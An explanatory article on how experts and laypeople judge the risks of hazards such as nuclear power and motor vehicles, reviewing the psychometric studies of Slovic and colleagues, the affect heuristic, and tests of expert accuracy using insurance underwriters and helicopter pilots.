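# Expert and lay judgments of risk, and whether expertise removes bias

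## What it means to compare expert and lay judgments of risk

Expert and lay judgments of risk are specialists' and the public's assessments of how dangerous something is, such as a nuclear power station, a pesticide, a vaccine or a motorcycle. Psychologists have compared the two since the late 1970s, when specialists and much of the public disagreed about nuclear power and industrial chemicals. An expert is a person with training and work experience in the hazard being judged, though the exact criteria vary between studies. Lay people are those without such training. In many studies they are students or members of a local club, who are not a representative sample of the public.

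The comparison matters for policy. If laypeople are simply misinformed, a government has reason to leave decisions about hazards to specialists and to educate everyone else. If specialists have biases of their own, or if the two groups mean different things by risk, the case for deference is weaker. The same question now arises with artificial intelligence. AI researchers, AI safety researchers and the public disagree about the chance of a catastrophe, and there is no record of past cases to check their estimates against.

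The research grew out of a disagreement about how to determine which risks people will accept. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer this from accident and benefit statistics, assuming that society had already reached a sensible balance between risks and benefits by trial and error. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards that bring the same benefit. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1986) recount in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that doubts about Starr's assumption led them and their colleagues to ask people directly, in a 1978 questionnaire study that later researchers have copied many times.

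### What "risk" can mean

The narrowest common meaning of risk is expected deaths per year, calculated by multiplying each possible death toll by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose one hazard kills 100 people every year, one at a time, while another kills nobody in most years but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people at once. Both have 100 expected deaths per year, since 100,000 divided by 1,000 is 100.

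Calling the second hazard riskier is not an arithmetical error. The person may take "risk" to mean the chance of a disaster, which is zero for the steady hazard and about 5 percent over fifty years for the other. Or the person may think the loss of a whole city is worse than the same number of deaths scattered over a thousand years. Some analysts have put that preference into a formula, in which the social harm of an accident with N deaths is N raised to a power *a*. Death statistics cannot settle the value of *a*. If *a* is 1, only the total number of deaths counts. If *a* is 1.2, the steady hazard still does 100 units of harm a year, but a single accident with 100,000 deaths does a million units, so the second hazard averages 1,000 units a year, ten times as much as the first.

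Slovic and colleagues doubted that any formula based on death tolls would be adequate. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania caused no immediate deaths, yet it led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and higher construction costs. They suggested that people treat some accidents as signals that a technology is less well understood than its operators believed. To test this, they asked 78 students to imagine an accident with one or two deaths for each of 30 hazards, and to rate how serious it would be and how far it would serve as a warning. The two ratings correlated at 0.94, although the researchers had told the students to hold the damage constant. So alarm at a small accident can be a reasonable response to evidence about larger ones.

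Broader definitions of risk also include fairness and control: who bears the harm, whether they chose it, and whether they can protect themselves. To measure risk more broadly, Fischhoff and two co-authors scored energy technologies on deaths, illness, dread and scientific uncertainty, multiplied each score by a weight and added the results. The ranking of the technologies depended on the weights. Slovic and colleagues concluded that "no one definition is correct, or suitable, for all problems", and that scientists have no special insight into what a society ought to value. This argument is persuasive about the weights, but it doesn't justify factual mistakes. Someone who believes that the second hazard in the example will kill 10,000 people in an average year is wrong under every definition.

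### How a psychometric study works

In a psychometric study, people rate many hazards on numerical scales, and researchers analyze the ratings statistically. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) is an example that closely repeats the 1978 study. In August 2013 the researchers recruited 83 Americans through an online labor market and kept the answers of 75. Participants judged thirty activities and technologies, from bicycles to surgery. To judge risk, 33 of them ranked the items, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. The other 42 judged benefits to society in the same way. Everyone then said whether each risk was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be.

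In the last part, all 75 people rated each item on nine seven-point scales. The scales covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon the harm follows, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how far skill or care can prevent the harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, whether it arouses gut-level dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. Some of the averages follow.

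| Hazard | Perceived risk | Dread (7 = most) | Kills many at once (7 = most) | Controllable (7 = most) | Unknown to those exposed (7 = most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 4.36 | 4.04 | 4.92 | 1.78 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 5.28 | 5.97 | 2.19 | 3.59 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 2.56 | 4.10 | 4.41 | 2.14 |
| Bicycles | 20 | 1.61 | 2.33 | 5.42 | 2.22 |
| Food coloring | 17 | 2.06 | 2.56 | 4.18 | 5.04 |

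The perceived-risk scores have no unit. The researchers asked people to consider "the risk of dying" but did not say whether that meant deaths across the country or the danger to each person who takes part. Mountain climbing scored 42, not far below motor vehicles, which makes more sense as a judgment of the danger to each climber than as a count of deaths.

The nine scales overlap a great deal. People tend to see the same hazards as both involuntary and uncontrollable, and they usually think that hazards unfamiliar to those exposed are also poorly understood by scientists. Factor analysis, which finds ratings that rise and fall together, reduces the nine scales to two main dimensions. Dread is the degree to which a hazard feels frightening, catastrophic, fatal and uncontrollable; nuclear power rates high on it and bicycles rate low. Unknown risk is the degree to which a hazard seems new,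 unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood. Food coloring rates higher on unknown risk than handguns do, but low on dread. Dread is more closely related than unknown risk to how risky laypeople say a hazard is and how strictly they want the government to regulate it.

These results have lasted. The 2013 group's ranking of the thirty risks correlated at 0.83 with the 1978 ranking. But they describe averages. When Slovic and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of 95 laypeople one hazard at a time, the correlation between a person's dread and that person's risk rating reached 0.20 for only 13 of 30 hazards. Some of that weakness is noise, because individuals use rating scales differently and make careless mistakes that averaging removes. Still, a finding that the public rates dreaded technologies as risky does not show that the people who dread nuclear power most are the ones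 who think it most dangerous.

### Feelings, worldviews and employers

Dread and perceived risk might go together because both express an earlier feeling about the activity. The affect heuristic is a mental short cut in which people judge risk and benefit from an overall good or bad feeling. In *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2003) use "affect" to mean a faint sense of goodness or badness, well short of fear. They trace the idea to a 1994 study in which Alhakami and Slovic found that people who liked an activity tended to rate its risks low and its benefits high, while people who disliked it did the reverse. They argue that actual risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, because a society has little reason to tolerate things that are both dangerous and useless.

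In the first of two experiments in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000), 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 items for risk and for benefit. About half of them had 5.2 seconds per item, a limit meant to make them rely less on analysis and more on feeling. Across students, the average correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. Correlations within each student's own ratings were also more negative under time pressure (−0.45, compared with −0.33 without it), but that difference was at the edge of statistical significance.

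In the second experiment, students in Oregon (the paper gives both 213 and 219 as their number) rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. Among those who read that nuclear power had a good safety record, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text had not mentioned benefits. But the texts moved the intended rating in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as the theory predicts 45 percent of the time and the opposite way 23 percent of the time.

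Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Telling participants that risk was high lowered their benefit ratings by about one point, and telling them it was low raised those ratings by 0.74. Telling them that benefit was high lowered their risk ratings by 0.62, but telling them it was low did not raise their risk ratings. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither experiment shows that feeling caused these changes. Participants might have reached the same ratings by inference, for instance by supposing that the country would not regulate an industry so carefully unless it was worth having.

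The inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit is also less general than is often assumed. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant correlation between average risk and average benefit across their thirty items. They say the 1978 data had none either, although the later papers on affect cite the 1978 study for a negative one. The Australian students' ratings did show a strong negative correlation across the hazards on their own list, −0.75 even without time pressure. The correlation evidently depends on which hazards are rated, or on who rates them.

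A worldview is a general attitude to authority, equality, individual freedom or technology in general that is associated with a person's risk judgments. Two people with the same facts about a pesticide may rate its risk differently because one distrusts large companies and the other distrusts regulators. In 1982, Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky made a similar point against the psychometric researchers, arguing that a focus on individual thinking misses the social processes that determine which risks a society fears.

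An affiliation effect is a correlation between experts' risk judgments and their type of employer, such as a difference between the judgments of toxicologists in industry and those in universities. The term does not imply a particular cause. Employers may shape opinions, or people may choose employers whose opinions they already share, which is called self-selection.

### Four questions about expertise

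The question "Does expertise remove bias?" combines four questions: whether experts give different answers from the public, whether their answers are closer to a known record, whether they are free of feelings that should not matter, and whether they are independent of their employers and of politics. A group can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, an engineer may know failure rates well and still skew an estimate in their employer's favor.

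A survey can establish whether experts and laypeople judge risk differently if both groups rate the same hazards under the same wording. The groups should also be alike in age, sex and schooling, or the analysis should at least adjust for the differences, since a gap may otherwise have nothing to do with expertise. It also helps to ask for estimates of deaths as well as ratings of "risk". In the surveys that Slovic and colleagues review, including a well-known one of thirty hazards, experts' risk ratings closely followed technical estimates of annual deaths, but laypeople's did not. Yet when laypeople were asked to estimate annual deaths, their figures were somewhat like the technical ones, so some of the disagreement was about what "risk" means.

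Even when experts and laypeople estimate the same quantity, a gap between their estimates does not show which group is wrong. If experts put the yearly chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000, the public puts it at 1 in 100 and the true figure is 1 in 1,000, both groups are off by a factor of ten. A researcher who scores laypeople by their distance from the experts has assumed that the experts are right. Agreement between the groups would not show that either is right, because both may have learned the same mistaken figure from the same source.

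Checking the accuracy of risk judgments requires a record that does not depend on the experts' opinion, such as death certificates, insurance claims or accident counts. For probabilities, the test is calibration, which is how closely the stated chances match how often the events happen. Such records exist for common hazards but are scarce for rare ones. Suppose experts put the chance of an accident at one facility at 1 in 1,000 a year, and the public puts it at 1 in 100. The probability of thirty years without an accident is 97 percent if the experts are right and 74 percent if the public is, so an accident-free record of that length barely favors either estimate. The test works only where there are many similar cases to pool. Over a thousand years of operation, added up across many similar facilities, the probability of no accident is 37 percent on the experts' estimate and less than 1 in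 20,000 on the public's.

Researchers can test whether feelings affect judgment without such a record, by changing something that should make no difference and seeing whether the judgment changes. The 2003 paper by Slovic and colleagues describes a test of this kind on experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. When told that 20 of every 100 patients like a certain Mr. Jones would commit an act of violence, 41 percent of the clinicians refused to discharge him. When told that such patients had a 20 percent chance of doing so, 21 percent refused. The two statements give the same probability, so at least one group was responding to something besides the evidence. Follow-up studies suggested that the first wording called up frightening images of violent patients. In other cases, it is harder to say what should make no difference. Dislike of a technology should not alter an estimate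 of how often it fails, but it is much less clear that horror at a slow or involuntary death should have no place in judging how bad the failure would be.

Testing whether employer or politics affects expert judgments of risk requires comparing experts with one another. Researchers can take people with the same training, measure their worldviews, and see whether those in industry, government and universities judge the same hazard differently. A single survey cannot show whether a job changed people's judgments or whether people who already held those judgments chose the job. Separating the two would require questioning the same people before they enter the field and again after some years in it, or following those who change employers. A difference between employers also does not show which group is wrong. If industry scientists rate a chemical as safer than university scientists do, the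 industry scientists may be underestimating the risk, the university scientists may be overestimating it, or both may be wrong.

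## The Oregon study in which experts and the public ranked thirty hazards

Much of the later argument about experts and the public goes back to one survey of thirty hazards. *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared a group of experts with three groups of laypeople: members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization; college students; and members of the Active Club, a service club of business and professional people. None of the lay groups was a random sample of Americans. The experts worked professionally in risk assessment, but no one specializes in everything on a list that ran from nuclear power and pesticides to surgery, police work and skiing, so they were judging most items outside their own field. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg later made this one of his objections to the study.

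All four groups ranked the thirty items and scored them, giving the least risky item a 10 and the others scores in proportion. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants later did the same. The researchers clarified some definitions, for example that deaths from motor vehicles should include cyclists and pedestrians hit by cars. They urged people to cross-check their scores and adjust them until they seemed right.

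### How the groups ranked the hazards

All three lay groups considered motorcycles, other motor vehicles and handguns very risky, and vaccinations, home appliances, power mowers and football fairly safe. But the League members and the students ranked nuclear power first of the thirty hazards, while the Active Club members ranked it eighth. The Active Club members also considered pesticides and spray cans much safer than the other two groups did. The students were more worried than the others about contraceptives and food preservatives, and less worried about swimming and mountain climbing. The size of the gap between experts and the public therefore depends on which lay group is compared with the experts.

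The experts disagreed with all three lay groups. They rated nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing as much less risky than laypeople did, but rated non-nuclear electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays as more risky. A general tendency among experts to play down the risks of technology would not produce this pattern, since X-rays and electric power are also technologies.

### Deaths in an ordinary year

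To find out what people meant by "risky", the researchers collected the best technical estimates they could find of how many Americans each hazard killed per year. They found estimates for 25 of the thirty hazards, but none for food coloring and four others. Some estimates, such as those for handguns and commercial aviation, came from counts of known victims. Others, including those for nuclear and fossil-fuel power plants, came from uncertain inferences about processes that nobody fully understood.

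Across the 25 hazards, the experts' average risk ratings correlated with annual deaths at 0.92, compared with 0.62 for the League members, 0.56 for the Active Club members and 0.50 for the students. Squaring these correlations shows that annual deaths account for about 85 percent of the variation in the experts' ratings and between 25 and 38 percent of the variation in the lay groups' ratings. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic and colleagues concluded that the experts equated the risk of an activity with the number of people it kills each year.

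The 0.92 correlation is not a score for accuracy, because the researchers did not ask everyone to estimate deaths and not all the technical figures were counts. An expert who had read the same reports as the researchers would score well on nuclear power even if the reports were wrong. Gene Rowe and George Wright later argued more generally that studies of this kind offer little evidence that experts are more accurate than the public.

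The researchers asked the League members and the students to estimate annual deaths directly. *Risk Perception and Judgment*, a set of notes for a school lesson, reproduces the averages, some of which appear below. They are geometric means, which are less affected by a few very large answers than ordinary averages are. For example, the geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 is 100, while their ordinary mean is 505.

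| Hazard | Technical estimate of deaths per year | League members | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 150,000 | 6,900 | 2,400 |
| Alcoholic beverages | 100,000 | 12,000 | 2,600 |
| Motor vehicles | 50,000 | 28,000 | 10,500 |
| Electric power | 14,000 | 660 | 500 |
| Surgery | 2,800 | 2,500 | 900 |
| X-rays | 2,300 | 90 | 40 |
| Police work | 160 | 460 | 390 |
| Commercial aviation | 130 | 280 | 650 |
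| Nuclear power | 100 | 20 | 27 |
| Mountain climbing | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Vaccinations | 10 | 65 | 52 |

Laypeople's estimates of annual deaths cover too narrow a range. The technical estimates run from 10 to 150,000, a factor of 15,000, while the League members' run from 20 to 28,000, a factor of 1,400. The League members badly underestimated the most common causes of death and overestimated some rare ones. These errors may explain part of their disagreement with the experts. For example, they put deaths from X-rays at 90 a year, when the technical estimate was 2,300, and they might well have rated X-rays as riskier if they had known the higher figure.

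The same explanation fails for nuclear power. Both lay groups ranked it as the riskiest of the thirty hazards, yet their estimates of its annual deaths, 20 and 27, were the lowest they gave for any hazard. The technical figure was 100, a geometric mean of estimates ranging from 16 to 600. Correcting the laypeople's estimates for an ordinary year would have meant telling them that nuclear power killed more people than they thought.

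These small numbers need some caution, because such estimates can depend on the starting figure people are given. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which people estimated deaths from forty causes after learning the true toll for one other cause. Some learned that motor vehicles killed 50,000 Americans a year, and others that electrocution killed 1,000. Those given the electrocution figure made lower estimates for most causes, in some cases by a factor of five. The League members' estimate of 20 nuclear deaths was also five times lower than the technical estimate of 100, so a different starting figure might have closed that gap. Nuclear power's position at the bottom of the list is firmer evidence, because changing the starting figure tends to move all the estimates in the same direction.

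### The disaster multiplier

If laypeople expected so few deaths from nuclear power, they must have had something else in mind when they rated it. They may have been thinking of a bad year instead of an ordinary one, so the researchers asked by what factor deaths would rise if next year were disastrous, and called this factor the disaster multiplier. Someone who expects 20 deaths in an average year and gives a multiplier of 500 expects 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year. A multiplier of 5,000 gives 100,000. Multipliers anywhere near that large would make no sense for motor vehicles, where a multiplier of 1.5 already raises an estimate of 28,000 deaths in an average year to 42,000 in a disastrous one.

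Slovic and colleagues did this calculation for nuclear power and found that almost 40 percent of the respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. The researchers concluded that disaster potential explained much or all of the gap between nuclear power's high risk rating and its low annual death toll.

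The multiplier measures how bad a disastrous year would be, but not how often such years occur. A person might expect 20 deaths in most years and 100,000 in a disastrous one. If disastrous years come once in 10,000 years, that person's expected deaths are about 30 a year, well below the technical estimate of about 100. The figure rises to about 100 if they come once in 1,250 years, and to about 1,020 if they come once a century. The person would answer both questions the same way in all three cases, so the answers alone don't show whether the person disagreed with the experts about how dangerous reactors were.

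Expected deaths can hardly explain why nuclear power ranked first, however. A disaster with 100,000 deaths would have to happen about every three and a half years to match the 28,000 deaths a year that the League members attributed to motor vehicles, and many people are unlikely to have believed that. Those who ranked nuclear power first were probably giving extra weight to large accidents, as in the formula that raises the number of deaths to a power *a*. If *a* is 1.2, a disaster with 100,000 deaths counts as a million single deaths, and one such disaster every 36 years would equal the toll of motor vehicles. If *a* is 1.5, one about every 1,100 years would be enough.

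Whether large accidents deserve extra weight is a question of values, and specialists have disagreed about it too. Chauncey Starr and Chris Whipple set out two opposing arguments in *Risks of Risk Decisions*, a 1980 article reprinted in Kunreuther's collection *Risk* (1982). The physicist Richard Wilson observed that small accidents killed about 2 million people a year worldwide, or 4 billion over 2,000 years. Society survives this because births replace the dead. But a single accident that killed 4 billion people, then the world's population, would be unacceptable even if it happened only once in 2,000 years. The economist Richard Zeckhauser argued that each death in a large accident harms society less, because fewer bereaved people remain. When a whole family dies together, there is no widow or orphan. Starr and Whipple considered this argument incomplete because it leaves out the value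 people place on the continuation of a family. Wilson's argument seems stronger for very large disasters, but it helps little in judging an accident that kills 10,000 people in a country of more than 200 million.

Disaster potential also leaves much unexplained. More than 60 percent of respondents expected no more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power even in a disastrous year, fewer than the League members expected from motor vehicles in an ordinary one. If many of these people also rated nuclear power among the riskiest items, they had some further reason. Most of the thirty items, such as bicycles and power mowers, have little or no potential for disaster, so the researchers described disaster potential as only a partial explanation of their overall results.

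### Dread in the lay ratings and the expert ratings

The researchers then asked all four groups to rate the hazards on nine scales, including voluntariness, controllability, novelty and dread. The experts' average ratings were much like everyone else's. All the groups placed nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale, as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. They placed X-rays and non-nuclear electric power well away from it, as more voluntary, more familiar, less dreaded and less likely to kill, although X-rays also involve radiation. Experts and laypeople also agreed that scientists understood most of the risks better than the people exposed to them did, except for activities such as mountain climbing, fire fighting and police work.

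Laypeople gave higher risk ratings to hazards that scored high on dread and on the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal. The experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics. The researchers predicted the League members' and students' average risk ratings from dread, lethality, estimated deaths in a normal year, and the disaster multiplier. The predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.95, so they accounted for about 90 percent of the variation. With only thirty hazards, four meaningless predictors would account for about 14 percent on average by chance.

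Expert ratings followed annual deaths so closely that only about 15 percent of their variation was left for anything else to explain. Saying that the experts took no account of dread is therefore largely the same as saying that they equated risk with deaths. The data support the conclusion that the experts could recognize the features of nuclear power that disturbed laypeople and still give it a low risk rating, but they do not show that the experts had no feelings about it. The experts rated nuclear power as a dreaded hazard, though they may have been reporting what they thought other people felt.

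### Misinformed, or answering a different question

One possible explanation for these results is that both groups were trying to judge the same thing and laypeople, who knew less about it, got it wrong. Another is that experts reported how many people a hazard kills in a typical year, while laypeople judged how bad it is, or could become, all things considered.

There is good evidence that laypeople were misinformed about many hazards. *Facts vs. Fears* describes a study in which students and League members judged how often 41 causes of death occur. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, but disease killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, but stroke killed about 11 times as many. Slovic and colleagues attributed much of this to availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples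 come to mind. The two newspapers that Slovic and Combs examined ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases, and people's mistakes closely matched the newspapers' emphasis. The researchers pointed out that this does not prove the newspapers caused the mistakes, because editors also print what readers already consider important.

For nuclear power, though, the laypeople's estimates of deaths in an ordinary year fell within the range of the technical ones, toward the lower end, so it is hard to say what they had got wrong about ordinary years. Their risk ratings are easier to understand if they took the question to include the worst that could happen, how people would die and whether anyone could stop it. The instructions did mention deaths, at least in the explanation of what to count under motor vehicles, so an expert had good reason to think that the researchers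 wanted a judgment about fatalities. But a "risk of death" can include a small chance of a huge number of deaths as well as the toll of an average year.

Some opponents of nuclear power worried about its political effects. In another chapter of Kunreuther's collection, Patrick Humphreys quotes the activist Anna Gyorgy, who feared that a society with nuclear power would need an authoritarian government to guard plutonium, which has a half-life of 24,000 years. Better accident statistics would not have addressed this fear. It is a reason to oppose nuclear power, and it may not belong in a rating of how risky the technology is, but a respondent who could give only one number might well take it into account.

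### How the researchers' emphasis changed

*Rating the Risks* opens by warning that if people's perceptions of hazards are faulty, efforts to protect the public and the environment will probably go wrong. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein did not start from the idea that experts and the public were each right in their own terms. But the article already contained the main evidence for a more generous view of laypeople, including the low estimates of nuclear deaths and the disaster multiplier.

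By August 1980, when the researchers wrote *Facts vs. Fears*, they had become more critical of the experts. They repeated the warning about faulty perceptions and still wanted schools to teach children about probability, but they also wrote that "Public fears of nuclear power should not be viewed as irrational". Laypeople knew that specialists disagreed about the chance of a serious accident and had been wrong before, as when doctors irradiated enlarged tonsils or officials let people watch atomic bomb tests at close range. The researchers said the evidence did not clearly favor either side's assessment of the overall risk. Vivid images of disaster could inflate the public's fears, and experts could easily overlook ways for a complicated system to fail.

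The researchers supported the point about experts with a study of car mechanics. People saw a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated what share of failures each one caused. Some saw a version that left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief such as vandalism, so they should have moved those failures into the category "all other problems". Based on the answers of people who saw the full diagram, students should have put 47 percent of failures there, but they put 14 percent. Mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience should have put 44 percent there, but they put 22 percent. The researchers described the mechanics as almost as insensitive as laypeople. That is a little harsh, because after subtracting the failures that each group put in that category even with the full diagram, the mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing failures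 there and the students only about 16 percent. Still, the mechanics failed to account for more than half of the missing failures.

The researchers concluded that excluding the public from decisions about hazards would be a mistake, even if experts were much better judges of risk, because most safety measures depend on the cooperation of many ordinary people. They asked experts to admit their own limitations, to recognize the public's concerns as legitimate and to educate people without propaganda.

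Later papers continued in this direction. *Perceived risk* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1981) began with the biases of laypeople and experts, and warned that faulty judgments by either group could misdirect efforts to manage risk. The chapter *Facts versus Fears* (1982) started from the premise that risk assessment is inherently subjective and needs both groups. That year the three researchers also contributed a chapter to Kunreuther's collection whose subtitle contrasts "perceived" with "actual" disagreements about risks. In 1984 Fischhoff and two different co-authors argued that no single definition of risk suits every problem, which makes it much harder to call the original study's laypeople wrong for ranking nuclear power first.

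### Disagreement about probability

The idea that experts and laypeople were answering different questions explains the low estimates of nuclear deaths better than lay ignorance does. But this explanation can hide a real disagreement about facts. Starr and Whipple cite a study of public attitudes in which differing beliefs about the probability of an accident explained most of the disagreement over nuclear power. If that is right, they argue, trying to settle the dispute by reconciling people's values is misdirected.

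Slovic and colleagues' own description of nuclear opponents in *Facts vs. Fears* supports Starr and Whipple on this point. The opponents considered a serious reactor accident likely within their lifetime and thought it could kill hundreds of thousands of people. An even chance of such an accident over fifty years is about 1.4 percent a year. If the accident killed 100,000 people, that would mean about 1,400 expected deaths a year, 14 times the central technical estimate and more than twice the highest one. Someone with those beliefs disagrees with the experts even if "risk" means only expected deaths. The questionnaires went to people who opposed nuclear power, so their answers can't be generalized to the public as a whole, and they don't show that the opponents, rather than the experts, were wrong.

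To separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values, researchers would have to ask experts and laypeople how likely they think an accident that kills, say, 10,000 people is, and how bad it would be compared with 10,000 separate deaths. If the groups gave similar probabilities but still rated the risk differently, they would disagree about values. If their probabilities were far apart, at least one group would be wrong about the facts, and the rating task in the Oregon study could not have shown which.

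## Insurance underwriters and other tests of accuracy

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed all nine studies published by then that compared expert and lay judgments of risk. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or that experts judge it more accurately.

The first conclusion is surprising, because seven of the nine studies reported a difference. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) reports that toxicologists, nuclear scientists, computer scientists and aquatic scientists generally saw less risk than laypeople did. One exception was a study of safety managers in North Sea oil and gas production, whose judgments resembled the public's. In the other, undergraduates rated the political riskiness of countries much as professional analysts did.

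Rowe and Wright objected that expertise might not have caused the differences. Age, sex, education and culture all correlate with risk judgments, and none of the nine studies matched its experts and laypeople on them. Several included little information about their participants. In *Aviation Risk Perception*, Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004) cite a later Dutch survey about the millennium bug as an example of unmatched groups. Of the computer experts, 93 percent were men and 88 percent were highly educated, compared with 63 and 41 percent of the laypeople.

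A mismatch of that size could explain some of the difference between the groups' ratings, but only a limited amount. Suppose that men rate a hazard 4 out of 10 and women rate it 6, whatever their training. A group that is 93 percent male would average 4.14, and one that is 63 percent male would average 4.74, a gap of 0.6 points due to sex alone. If the actual gap were two points, most of it would need another explanation, which might be education, expertise or something else. The review therefore shows that nobody had isolated the effect of expertise, but the differences between the groups may still be real.

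There was even less evidence about accuracy. Only the Oregon study of thirty hazards had compared experts' and lay people's answers with death rates. Its fifteen experts included a geographer and a lawyer, as Rae and Alexander (2017) point out in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*. The study had also asked participants to rate "risk" rather than estimate deaths.

Rae and Alexander add that experts in the studies disagreed with one another, which they treat as a strong sign of inaccuracy. Disagreement does prove that some individuals are wrong, but their average can still be accurate. If one expert expects 100 deaths, another expects 300 and the true number is 200, the average is exactly right. Rowe and Wright's second conclusion is best understood as a report of missing evidence, because eight of the nine studies had no true value to compare the answers with. Those studies could not have detected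 greater accuracy among experts even if it existed.

### The underwriters and the students

The next year the two reviewers and Fergus Bolger published a more direct test. *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) compared life insurance underwriters with university students. Underwriters decide whether to insure an applicant and on what terms, so they have to judge how likely a medical condition is to kill someone. In 1978 the psychologist James Shanteau had suggested testing life insurance analysts, in a comment on early research into how well laypeople estimate causes of death.

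The researchers asked about frequencies instead of "risk". Participants estimated two probabilities for a varied set of potentially lethal events. The marginal probability is the chance that a person will die of a condition. The conditional probability is the chance that someone who already has the condition will die of it. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 catches a disease each year and that it kills half of them. The marginal probability is 1 in 20,000 a year and the conditional probability is 1 in 2. The chief underwriter told the researchers that conditional estimates were the core of his daily work. Marginal estimates were an unusual task even for underwriters.

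Few people are used to stating such small probabilities, so participants also compared the events in pairs. They judged which event in each pair caused more deaths and how many times more, then made the same comparison for how lethal the events were to the people they affected.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Order of the events, from direct estimates | Both groups did quite well |
| Size of the direct estimates | Both groups estimated too high; the students were no worse than the underwriters |
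| Which event in a pair kills more people, or is more lethal | The underwriters did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant |
| How many times more | The underwriters did significantly better, but both groups gave ratios that were too small |

Someone can make both of the shared errors and still rank the events correctly. Suppose one condition kills 1,000 people per million and another kills 10. A person who estimates 3,000 and 300 has correctly identified the more common cause of death, but both estimates are too high, and their ratio is 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. The League members in the Oregon study also gave estimates that covered too narrow a range.

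Wright and colleagues concluded that the underwriters were slightly better on several measures. Rae and Alexander consider this a poor result under ideal conditions, since the task resembled the underwriters' work and the underwriters regularly saw mortality data. This criticism is too strong for the marginal estimates, which were not part of the underwriters' job, but fair for the conditional estimates, which they make for a living and where the students' direct estimates were as good as theirs.

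Working underwriters and university students also presumably differ in age, a weakness that Rowe and Wright had criticized in other comparisons. Students may be better with numbers than most people, in which case underwriters might have a larger advantage over the general public than over students.

The way underwriters learn their job may explain why they did no better. Wright, Bolger and Rowe report in their 2009 chapter that insurers assess trainees by how closely the trainees' judgments match those of senior colleagues. After training, underwriters rarely find out whether a judgment was correct. For example, an applicant they should have turned down might not die until twenty years into a 25-year policy. Experience could therefore make underwriters agree more with one another without making them more accurate.

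### Experienced and trainee helicopter pilots

Thomson and colleagues tried to remove the differences in background by comparing helicopter pilots and trainees who had attended the same military academy and army aviation school. The 36 experienced pilots had flown 2,412 hours on average, and the 28 trainees had flown 55. All were Turkish men, but the researchers could not match the groups on age, which averaged about 34 for the pilots and 23 for the trainees. The trainees had already begun to study flight safety, so the study compares experts with beginners, and its results may not apply to the public.

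All participants rated the riskiness of thirteen kinds of incident from 0 to 100. The researchers then compared the ratings with how often each kind had occurred.

| Incident | Share of recorded incidents | Pilots' average rating | Trainees' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking a wire, water or the ground in very low flight | 11.1% | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| Drop in power | 11.1% | 58.5 | 59.7 |
| Tail rotor shaft breakage | 3.7% | 81.3 | 74.8 |
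| Main rotor blade failure | 2.5% | 60.4 | 76.9 |
| Lightning strike | 0% | 48.5 | 68.9 |
| Bird strike | 0% | 30.3 | 46.3 |
| Electrical failure | 0% | 29.6 | 49.8 |

The pilots rated five incidents significantly lower than the trainees did: hydraulic failure and the last four in the table, which were the rarest of the thirteen. The correlation between a pilot's ratings and the recorded frequencies averaged 0.29. For the trainees the average was −0.04, essentially no relation, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

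The correlation of 0.29 isn't directly comparable with the Oregon experts' 0.92, because the Oregon figure comes from group averages, in which individual quirks cancel out. Group averages in the aviation study give correlations of about 0.47 for the pilots and 0.26 for the trainees. The incident record is also small. The published percentages fit a total of 81 incidents, which would mean nine drops in power and only two main rotor blade failures, so chance could easily have changed the order of the incident types.

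This is also difficult to treat as a test of accuracy because the researchers asked about "riskiness", and the pilots seem to have considered how bad an incident would be as well as how often it happens. When Thomson and colleagues held frequency constant, the pilots' risk ratings still had an average correlation of 0.43 with their ratings of how likely an incident was to injure or kill someone. A pilot who rates tail rotor shaft breakage at 81 may know that it is rare. The trainees may also have known more about frequencies than their ratings suggest.

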